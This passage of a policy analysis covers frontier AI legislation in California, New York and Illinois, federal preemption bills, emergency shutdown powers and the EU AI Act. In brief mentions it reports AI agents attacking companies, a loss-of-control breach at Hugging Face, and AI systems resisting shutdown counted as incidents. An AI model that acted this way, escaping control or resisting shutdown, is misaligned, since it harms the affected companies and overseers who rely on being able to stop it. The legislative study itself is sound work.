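The incidents had a clearer effect on Newsom's next step. On September 18 he signed Executive Order N-9-26, which moved the opening of the auditor registry from January 2029 to December 2027. In the order, he also asked experts whether the state should require a "kill switch" for frontier models, place independent verifiers inside AI companies, require outside checks of companies' safety reports, and widen the definition of a reportable incident. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* notes that the request about reportable incidents covered loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.

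Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that Newsom had vetoed some of these ideas two years earlier. The experts were Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Gillian Hadfield and Jason Goldman, three of whom had worked for the White House or the federal AI Safety Institute. The resulting recommendations, which Newsom released on November 18, would restore much of what SB 53 had left out and in places go beyond SB 1047.

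| Subject | SB 53 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each company writes its own | The state sets a minimum |
| Outside testing | Company discloses whether it used any | Compulsory, by licensed organizations, from training to deployment |
| Shutdown | No duty | Developers prove they can do it, and the state can order it in an emergency |
| Critical incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 48 hours, and for more kinds of incident |
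| Whistleblowers | Employees who work on the most serious safety risks | Also contractors and former employees |
| AI that designs AI | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Companies disclose the computing power they use for it, and the state can limit it |

The last row contains a new kind of compute-reporting rule, based on how much computing power a company uses to automate its own research. It would give officials an indicator of recursive self-improvement.

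The shutdown power would be the first of its kind in the state. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Their order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift it once the danger had passed. SB 1047 would have required only that developers be able to shut down their own models.

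The experts also wanted to keep auditors from becoming too friendly with the companies that pay them. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. The experts suggested that officials might assign each company an auditor, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

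Newsom's renewed interest in the audit and shutdown requirements is stronger evidence about turnover than his signature on SB 53, because this time he moved toward stricter rules rather than a compromise. Several pressures had changed at once. AI agents had attacked real companies, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for binding regulation, and Newsom was preparing a likely presidential campaign against a party that opposed such regulation. Wiener's vetoed bill had kept both requirements in circulation for two years, so little had to be invented. Kingdon expected failed proposals to become useful in this way when attention returned.

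The recommendations bind no one until the legislature acts. It returns on December 7, 2026, and any bill it passes next year will go to a new governor, Xavier Becerra, also a Democrat. Wiener will be in Congress, having won the seat held by Pelosi, who had criticized his first bill. Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". He does not mention compulsory audits in the pledge as CalMatters quotes it.

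## The spread of frontier AI laws among US states

By July 2026, New York and Illinois had followed California in adopting a frontier AI law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as sharing a core template, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. A Republican legislator in Utah tried to pass a similar law and failed. Colorado's legislature replaced a different kind of AI law before companies had to comply with it.

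### How one government's choice affects another's

Political scientists call the spread of policies between governments policy diffusion. In a 2008 study of antismoking laws in 675 US cities, Charles Shipan and Craig Volden found evidence of four mechanisms:

- Learning: a government adopts a policy because it seems to have worked elsewhere.
- Imitation: a government copies another that it wants to resemble, without much evidence about results.
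- Competition: a government adjusts its rules to attract businesses or stop them leaving.
- Coercion, or pressure from above: a higher level of government uses laws, money or threats to influence a lower one.

Imitation's influence faded sooner than that of the other three. Larger cities were better at learning from others and harder to coerce.

Other states had little chance to learn whether California's SB 53 made AI safer. Governor Hochul agreed to align New York's law with it in December 2025, before SB 53 had taken effect, and California has yet to publish a summary of incident reports. But legislators could see that the bill was politically workable, because a governor had signed it and developers had shown that they could accept it.

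Competition between states over these laws is probably weak, because a developer cannot escape them by moving its offices. New York's law covers any model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a company would have to give up its New York customers to avoid it.

### New York adopts California's text

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a much stricter bill in March 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would originally have required a yearly outside audit and protected employees who reported dangers. Developers would also have had to tell the attorney general each year how much they had spent on compute to train their frontier models, a compute-reporting rule in dollars instead of operations. Fines could have reached 5 percent of that amount for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones.

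Legislators had removed all of this by the time they passed the bill in June. The passed version, as published by the New York State Senate, set fixed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million. It still banned developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and required them to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

Governor Hochul signed the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 on condition that legislators change it, and signed the changes on March 27, 2026. The amendments replace the earlier text and drop its ban on risky releases. The new text takes its definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk from California, along with the list of subjects that a safety framework must cover. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*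 (2026) also lists the audit and the employee protections among the provisions the amendments removed, but only the March 2025 version of the bill contained them.

New York copied parts of California's law but requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners and help fund a new office in the Department of Financial Services. According to Cooley, this office can write regulations and consider additional reporting duties, while California's agency has no similar power. New York could therefore strengthen its rules without another vote in the legislature.

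Hochul had signed the bill on the condition that it would be changed, so the law's repeal three months later is better understood as the end of the bargaining over the bill than as a dismantling of the law. The changes also added requirements that developers publish a report on each new frontier model and that large developers send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

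New York copied California's definitions, including a gap in how they treat loss of control. Under the bill passed in June 2025, a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request could count as a safety incident if its behavior gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That might have covered behavior like the Hugging Face breach. The amended law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, the same limit that left the breach outside SB 53. Illinois also copied this definition, and its governor signed the law five days before the breach.

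### Illinois restores the outside audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to Dougherty (2026), lawmakers estimated that Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40 percent of the US AI market. The table shows how the main provisions changed from state to state.

| Provision | California, SB 53 | New York, as passed in June 2025 | New York, as amended in March 2026 | Illinois, SB 315 |
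|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm covered | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 people, or at least $1 billion | Same as California | Same as California |
| Ban on risky releases | None | Yes | None | None |
| Outside audit | None | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
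| Maximum fine (first, later violations) | $1 million, $1 million | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million | $1 million, $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection specific to frontier AI | Yes | None | None | Yes |
| Ownership statement and fee | None | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |

Illinois combined California's definitions with New York's deadlines, fines and ownership statements. Its audit clause closely follows the one that New York dropped in 2025, including the assessment of "internal controls" and the lead auditor's signature. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have required a yearly audit. A provision can therefore spread from a failed bill, which researchers would miss if they tracked only enacted laws.

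Illinois legislators added some protections for the auditor's independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Developers may comply with the Illinois law by following an equivalent federal one, but only if the federal law also requires comparable audits, which makes it harder for a weaker federal rule to replace the state's.

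Gounardes is now trying to bring audits back to New York. His bill of May 15, 2026 (New York State Senate, 2026) would require a yearly outside audit of whether a developer follows its framework. From 2029, only state-accredited verifiers could do these audits. The progress of Illinois's SB 315 may have encouraged him, but Illinois had not yet passed the bill, so he was not copying an existing law.

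Support for SB 315 crossed party lines. The House passed it 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to NBC News figures quoted by anintent. Da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that OpenAI backed the bill and industry trade groups opposed it. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) described the law as modeled on those of California and New York, so the Republicans evidently did not find the association embarrassing.

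Crowell & Moring concluded that the three states had created "essentially a national framework". That fairly describes the laws' effect on the largest developers, which do business in all three, but by mid-2026 Connecticut was the only other state to have adopted any part of the template. It took the whistleblower protections but left out risk assessments, incident reports and audits.

### Utah and pressure from Washington

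Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, designed Utah's HB 286 to combine child protection plans for large chatbots with frontier safety rules like California's, including the 15-day deadline for incident reports. The combination appealed to legislators in both parties. In Illinois, Democrat Daniel Didech proposed a similar combination, with outside audits, in the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

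Utah's HB 286 passed a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. The office said the White House was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate three weeks later.

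By calling Fiefia's bill "unfixable", the White House ruled out a compromise, so he could not win its support by removing a clause. Hochul, by contrast, specified what would satisfy her when she objected to New York's bill, and Anthropic's concerns led to amendments in Illinois.

The letter had no legal force, and its timing alone does not prove that it stopped the Utah bill, because Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year and many bills run out of time. Still, Broadband Breakfast concluded that the White House had helped stop it. This is plausible, because Republican leaders in Utah had more reason to heed a Republican president than Democrats in Illinois did. Shipan and Volden also found that smaller cities are easier to pressure. If this holds for states, Utah would be easier to pressure than Illinois, which is larger.

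Fiefia's career survived the White House's opposition. In June he defeated Dan McCay, a sitting state senator, in a Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, though voters may have chosen him for many reasons. He also leads a national task force on state AI policy with Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat. Such groups help policies spread between states that are not neighbors and are governed by different parties.

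### Colorado replaces its AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered AI systems that helped make decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. It required the systems' developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law could therefore apply to a small company's hiring software but not to a frontier model that nobody used for such decisions.

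Colorado Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the state's AI law in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. They first postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a much narrower law, before any court had tested the original. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) describes a "near total collapse" that year of broad state protections against discrimination by algorithms.

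The case still bears on how AI laws end, because it tests the expectation that statutes are hard to remove. Colorado's legislature replaced its own statute within two years, with the same governor in office and the same party in control. The postponement may have made this easier, because companies had not yet built their operations around the law and nobody could point to a person it had protected. Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, so legislators there will have a similar period in which they can change their minds with little disruption.

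Frontier AI laws may be less vulnerable to reversal than Colorado's AI act was. The Colorado act affected employers, banks, landlords and hospitals throughout the state, so it had far more potential opponents than a law that covers a handful of AI companies. Local business opposition was also not the only pressure on Colorado's legislators, because federal officials had criticized the act too. The legislators replaced the act rather than repealing it outright.

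### Research on state AI lawmaking

Researchers have mostly studied state AI bills of all kinds, because frontier bills are too few for statistical analysis. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examines 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. Its main model uses one observation per state per year, until the state adopts its first AI law, to estimate what makes adoption more likely in a given year.

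States were less likely to adopt an AI law when unemployment or inflation was high, perhaps because legislators feared that voters saw AI as a threat to jobs. There was weaker evidence that full Democratic control made adoption somewhat more likely. Whether a neighboring state had already adopted an AI law made no significant difference. However, the model estimated the effects of 15 factors from at most 27 first adoptions, so this is not strong evidence against diffusion. States may also copy states that aren't neighbors, as New York copied California.

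Parinandi and colleagues also analyzed more than 1,700 individual votes in 32 final roll calls. On bills that protected consumers from AI, Democrats had an estimated 99.8 percent chance of voting yes, compared with 84 percent for Republicans. They found no clear party gap on other AI bills, such as those promoting economic development. The parties' votes on AI grew further apart over the period, and by its last year AI divided them more than the average issue did.

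In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied what sets off such divisions. They invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey in December 2021, and 129 from 44 states replied.

| Survey question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Regard AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern | 76 percent | 70 percent |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67 percent | 38 percent |
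| Prefer less formal oversight | 33 percent | 53 percent |
| Prefer industry self-regulation | None | 8 percent |

The parties therefore agreed more on the danger than on how to address it. One exception was requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, which 45 percent of legislators supported, with no significant difference between the parties.

Jacobson and colleagues then studied debates over four AI measures in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. In 2019 Idaho's Republican-controlled legislature voted unanimously to open the software used in bail decisions to public inspection, but only after supporters dropped a requirement to prove that it was free of bias. Colorado's 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican support after six academics backed it. They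 call the tactic behind such results "subsystem shopping", in which advocates attach a new issue to a policy field where the parties are less divided.

The survey predates ChatGPT, had a response rate of only about 2 percent, and included no Californians. The case studies include only measures that passed, so they cannot show why bills fail.

*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2026) compared 385 AI bills that legislators had introduced by October 2025. The study used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome rather than estimating each condition's average effect. Younger Democratic-leaning states and wealthy states with Democratic governors introduced the most bills. The researchers concluded that states face two barriers: a lack of money and administrative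 capacity, and ideological resistance to regulation.

Introducing a bill is easy, however, and most bills never pass. The results also seem to contain a coding problem, since they count Virginia both among states with Republican governors and among states with Democratic ones.

Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, found that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by July 1, compared with 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025. The 29 states included 61 percent of the states that Republicans fully controlled (about 14 of 23) and 69 percent of those that Democrats fully controlled (about 11 of 16). The gap would have closed if two more Republican-controlled states had enacted AI laws.

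The fall in the number of states might reflect federal pressure, but 10 of the 21 states without a new law were still in session. Brennen also checked whether states with more federal broadband money at risk had held back. States that had passed AI laws stood to lose an average of $742 million, compared with $921 million for those that had not. California was expected to pass AI laws too, and counting it among the states that had would reverse the comparison.

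### Party, capacity and the AI industry

The findings about AI bills in general apply only partly to frontier laws. Both parties pass AI laws, particularly on companion chatbots, on which eight Republican-controlled states and six Democratic-controlled ones passed laws in the first half of 2026. But the only states that have passed frontier laws, California, New York and Illinois, were under full Democratic control. If three states were picked at random, the chance that all three would be among the 16 that Democrats controlled would be (16/50) × (15/49) × (14/48), or about 3 percent. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because New York and Illinois copied California instead of acting independently.

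The roll-call findings fit frontier laws less well. They imply that laws protecting the public from AI should divide legislators by party, yet every voting member of the Illinois House supported a frontier law. Jacobson and colleagues offer a likely explanation, which is that disclosure of new and unfamiliar dangers does not remind legislators of old party disputes, whereas racial discrimination does. The committee vote in Utah is also consistent with this explanation. Party seems to affect how ordinary members vote less than it affects which bills leaders let through and whose requests those leaders take seriously.

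The effect of legislative capacity is harder to separate from that of party. The National Conference of State Legislatures classifies ten state legislatures as full-time or nearly full-time. In mid-2026 Democrats fully controlled five of these states: California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Hawaii. The first three have frontier laws, and Massachusetts has a bill. None of the 11 other Democratic-controlled states had passed a full frontier law, which suggests that a professional legislature helps. But states need less expertise when they can copy existing bills, and Fiefia wrote a bill for a legislature that meets for 45 days. Capacity may matter more for negotiating with companies and resisting outside pressure than for drafting.

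The presence of the AI industry explains little about which states adopted frontier AI laws. California is home to most of the leading companies, but Illinois has none of the main frontier developers and adopted the strictest of the three laws. Washington State, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters, had no frontier law despite full Democratic control. A large local industry may draw legislators' attention to AI, but it also gives them reason to worry about how regulation would affect local employers.

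Party control is the best single explanation for where frontier laws passed, though legislative capacity may also be a condition. The 2027 sessions will help show whether capacity matters, because Democrats won full control of six more states in November 2026. If party control is enough, some of those six that have part-time legislatures should pass frontier laws too. If capacity also matters, the next laws should come mainly from states with full-time legislatures, such as Massachusetts.

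## Federal attempts to override state AI rules

President Trump could revoke Biden's order on his own, but he cannot revoke the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. From 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House instead tried to override state AI rules through federal law. By December 2026, they had not displaced any state frontier law, and the leading House bill to override those laws had come to include duties stricter in several respects than any state's.

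### Ceilings, floors and freezes

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also expressly bar states from regulating a subject. This is called preemption, and it removes a state rule by moving the decision to the federal government, a change of arena in Bauer and Knill's terms. Companies that could not defeat mandatory audits in Illinois can therefore try again at the federal level.

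Suppose a federal law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. If the law is a ceiling, states cannot set a stricter deadline, such as 48 hours. If it is a floor, they can, but the federal deadline overrides weaker ones, such as California's 15 days. A temporary freeze stops states from making or enforcing rules for a set period, whether or not Congress replaces them with a federal rule.

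Federal statutes can displace state law directly. An executive order binds federal officials, not the states, so a president can use one to order lawsuits or, where Congress allows it, to attach conditions to grants. Agencies can override state law by regulation if Congress gave them power over the subject. An agency policy statement only explains how the agency reads existing law. A company can cite the statement when suing a state, but courts may disagree with it.

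### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill. The Senate can pass such budget bills with a simple majority, so Republicans needed no Democratic votes. But Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, forced a vote on the ban, and on July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 to 1.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) attributes the defeat to the argument that states would lose tools they were already using to protect workers and consumers. The ban also came with no federal AI rules, so it offered its opponents nothing in return. Still, opposition to preemption was weaker than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was bound to lose. The administration tried to add preemption to another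 bill later that year and failed again.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump then acted alone. His order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), complains that fifty sets of state rules burden companies, that some states force "ideological bias" into models, and that some regulate beyond their borders. The only state law it singles out is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. The order gave federal officials several tasks:

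- The attorney general would form a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days and deny those states some of their federal broadband money, the part not spent on building networks.
- Other agencies would consider withholding grants from states that did not agree to stop enforcing such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that preempted conflicting state laws.
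- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws.
- White House advisers would propose a preemption law to Congress, leaving alone state laws on child safety and on states' own use of AI.

The FCC's task is most directly relevant to frontier laws, which consist mostly of reporting and disclosure requirements. But the FCC regulates communications, and Congress has not clearly given it power over AI models. Broadband Breakfast reported that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, objected to the FCC's involvement.

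The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 act, but the state replaced the act before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No court had ruled on the administration's legal theories by the end of November 2026. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

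Judging by Brennen's comparison, the threat to broadband funds had no clear effect on which states legislated. The White House may have achieved more with its letter to Utah's Republican Senate leader.

### A framework and a draft bill

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The trade association CCIA welcomed its emphasis on American leadership, while EPIC called the framework "light on protection". It was only a recommendation, so it would not change state laws until Congress acted on it.

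Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. They argued that AI policy could last only "if it's written by both parties", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The 269-page draft would have stopped states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but left them free to regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft itself does not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them.

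In exchange, companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would have been written into statute and received $300 million over three years. The freeze and the transparency and audit duties would all have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. If Congress had deadlocked, the federal duties would have lapsed, but states could have legislated again.

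Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption clause a "generational mistake", and his group ran ads against it in Trahan's home state. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Broadband Breakfast reported that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned on June 16 that technology companies would "weaponize" the clause in court.

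The lawmakers' fear was plausible because the line between developing and using a model is unclear. For example, a state might bar chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. That seems to be a rule about use, but a company could argue that it also regulates development because complying would require retraining the model.

### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

On July 1 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement. Under the theory set out in Trump's order, a state law that requires a developer to alter a model's truthful answers makes the developer deceive users, which federal law forbids. The proposed statement calls a law like Colorado's "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

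Trump's order had set a deadline of March 11, so the proposal was almost four months late. By then Colorado had already replaced its act. The statement was still a proposal in late November. The theory would hardly affect frontier laws, since a company can publish a safety plan or report an incident without changing its model's answers.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as legislative text for one part of the June draft. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, it places cumulative duties on three groups:

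- Every frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained or begun training a model above 10^26 operations, would publish a report on each new model it releases. It would also report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- Large frontier developers would also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it, and disclose their owners. Normally every three months, they would report on risks from models they use internally.
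- Very large frontier developers would also hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, with a report at least every six months.

Under the bill, each large developer would choose its own risk thresholds and assess its frontier models against them. The bill does not list particular tests, but a new under secretary of commerce would write minimum requirements for the developers' frameworks.

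A verification organization would judge whether the company's plan was good enough, whereas Illinois's auditors only check compliance. The plan would be good enough if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard could be permissive. If a verifier multiplied probability by damage, a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 trillion in damage would count as $1 billion, and a model expected to bring $5 billion in benefits would pass. Nobody can estimate such a probability with much confidence, so the result would depend heavily on the verifier's judgment.

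The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after a new finding. Other federal officials, including the president, could not use other means to restrict a model on the same grounds. This rule might have prevented officials from using export controls against Fable and Mythos in June, depending on the reasons they gave.

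Unlike California's SB 53, the bill counts a loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. The bill uses training compute to decide which companies have duties, but it does not revive Biden's compute reports, so those companies would not have to tell the government about planned training runs.

### What states could no longer do

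Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the provision targets. The word "new" could still cause a dispute, because a state might argue that duties already in force are exempt.

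The ban on state rules would protect any company that builds an AI model, but the federal duties would apply only above 10^26 operations. A state could not require the developer of a smaller model to disclose catastrophic risks, even though federal law would require nothing of that developer. Officials could widen this gap by raising the compute threshold.

The bill's ban on state rules could also take effect before its federal duties to publish frameworks and undergo audits. Those duties would begin a year after the bill became law, but the bill sets no separate date for the ban, so the ban would normally apply at once.

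States would keep their general laws, such as the nuisance law behind California's suit against OpenAI. They could still protect children, regulate those who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. The three barred areas do not obviously include whistleblower protection or the emergency shutdown power that California's experts proposed in November. State attorneys general could sue to enforce many of the federal duties, but a federal suit over the same violations would take priority.

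### Trahan's revision

On November 19, after Democrats won Congress, Trahan released an outline that would make section 9(b) a federal minimum, overriding only state laws that are less protective. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan might proceed without him. Broadband Breakfast reported on November 29 that she had not yet published the full text of the revised bill.

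The full text will need to explain how to compare a state law with the federal one. California's SB 53 is less protective in its reporting deadline, which is 15 days rather than the federal 72 hours. But it is more protective in its coverage, because its heavier duties apply to any frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, while the federal ones apply only to developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A court that compared the laws clause by clause could preserve much of SB 53, whereas one that compared each law as a whole might preserve all of it or none.

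### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a narrower bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is meant to ensure that companies can shut down their most powerful systems when the government orders it. Its backers include Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) |
|---|---|---|
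| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | Companies that offer others a system built with over $100 million of computing and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| Main duties | Disclosure and audits, plus outside assessment of the largest developers | Keeping the ability to restrict or shut down a system |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the Commerce Department | Within 15 days, to the Department of Homeland Security |
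| Basis for an emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |
| Effect on state AI laws | Bars state duties in three areas | No general preemption |
| House committee | Energy and Commerce; also Science, Space, and Technology | Homeland Security |

Under the Kill Switch Act, some behavior would count as an incident even if it caused no harm, such as a system resisting shutdown. The bill would conflict with the FRONTIER Act if Congress passed both unchanged, because under the FRONTIER Act the federal government could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through an order from the commerce secretary.

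Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. The Kill Switch Act was also in committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants his bill passed before this Congress ends on January 3. If the two bills haven't passed by then, they will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, with its own federal floor.

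### One rulebook or many

CCIA's estimate of a $600 billion federal saving is the most specific argument for a single rulebook. About $561 billion of it is tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so most of the saving disappears if state laws do little to slow adoption. The estimate also provides little information about frontier laws. In the same analysis, CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast. SB 53 was the only frontier law among them when CCIA published the analysis that November.

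At a debate in Washington on December 1, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He argued that such conflicts hurt small businesses most. This is a reasonable complaint about consumer laws, but frontier laws put their heavier duties on a few rich companies, which can usually satisfy all three states by meeting the strictest deadline.

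A better argument for federal frontier rules is that a catastrophe would not stop at a state border. Even Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill the White House opposed, said in the debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He wants states to keep authority over matters such as child safety, deepfakes and fraud.

Fiefia criticized the idea of a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He also called the states "laboratories of democracy", whose different approaches give Congress examples to build on. The FRONTIER Act supports this second argument. Its yearly audit closely follows Illinois's, including the lead auditor's signature and the 30-day deadline for publication, and its 72-hour incident deadline matches New York's and Illinois's. But the bill's sponsors borrowed the states' drafting before Illinois's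 audits had begun, so they had no results from those audits to learn from.

Butler proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. Some conservatives also want to keep some state rules. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wants federal standards to distinguish protections such as transparency and child safety from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

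### From a ban to binding federal rules

Each attempt to override state AI rules by statute offered more in return than the last. The 2025 moratorium contained no federal safeguards, and nearly every senator voted against it. The June 2026 draft added audits and fines to win over Democrats, because an ordinary bill normally needs their votes to pass the Senate. The FRONTIER Act then narrowed the ban on state rules and added emergency powers. Herweg and colleagues describe this kind of package deal.

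Trahan's November outline proposed more federal duties and less preemption. Bargaining does not explain this so well, because if industry accepted the duties only in exchange for preemption, then offering less preemption should have meant fewer duties. The midterms had given Democrats more power, and the summer's incidents had strengthened the case for regulation, so she no longer had to concede as much.

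The revised bill may lose supporters who wanted uniform rules. In a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, had backed the July version as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". A federal floor would leave stricter state laws in place, so companies would still have to follow several sets of rules. But Lieu has said he would reject a ceiling, which would override those laws, and at least one conservative Republican opposes any preemption. Sponsors need a text that satisfies Democrats who want to protect state laws without losing the few Senate Republicans they need. Hashim expects Congress to pass such a bill in early 2027. Butler did not expect a law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident of one either.

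## The European Union's rules for the largest models

In December 2026, Congress was still negotiating, but the largest models had been subject to binding duties in the European Union for sixteen months. The duties come from the AI Act, which applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not include them. A 2026 amendment delayed much of the rest of the law but left these duties in place.

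### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so software for screening job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. General-purpose models do not fit this scheme, because one model can write poems, screen applicants and answer questions about chemistry. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, traces the problem through successive drafts. Several of these drafts came from the Council, where a different national government takes the chair every six months.

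| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific duties |
| November 2021 | Council draft, Slovenia in the chair | Covered only when intended for, or built into, a regulated use |
| June 2022 | Council draft, France in the chair | Some high-risk duties before sale, unless the provider ruled out all high-risk uses |
| December 2022 | Council's negotiating position | Duties to be settled later in separate legislation |
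| June 2023 | Parliament's negotiating position | Special duties for all "foundation models", including openly released ones |
| December 2023 | Agreement between the institutions | Light duties for most models, heavier ones for those with systemic risk |

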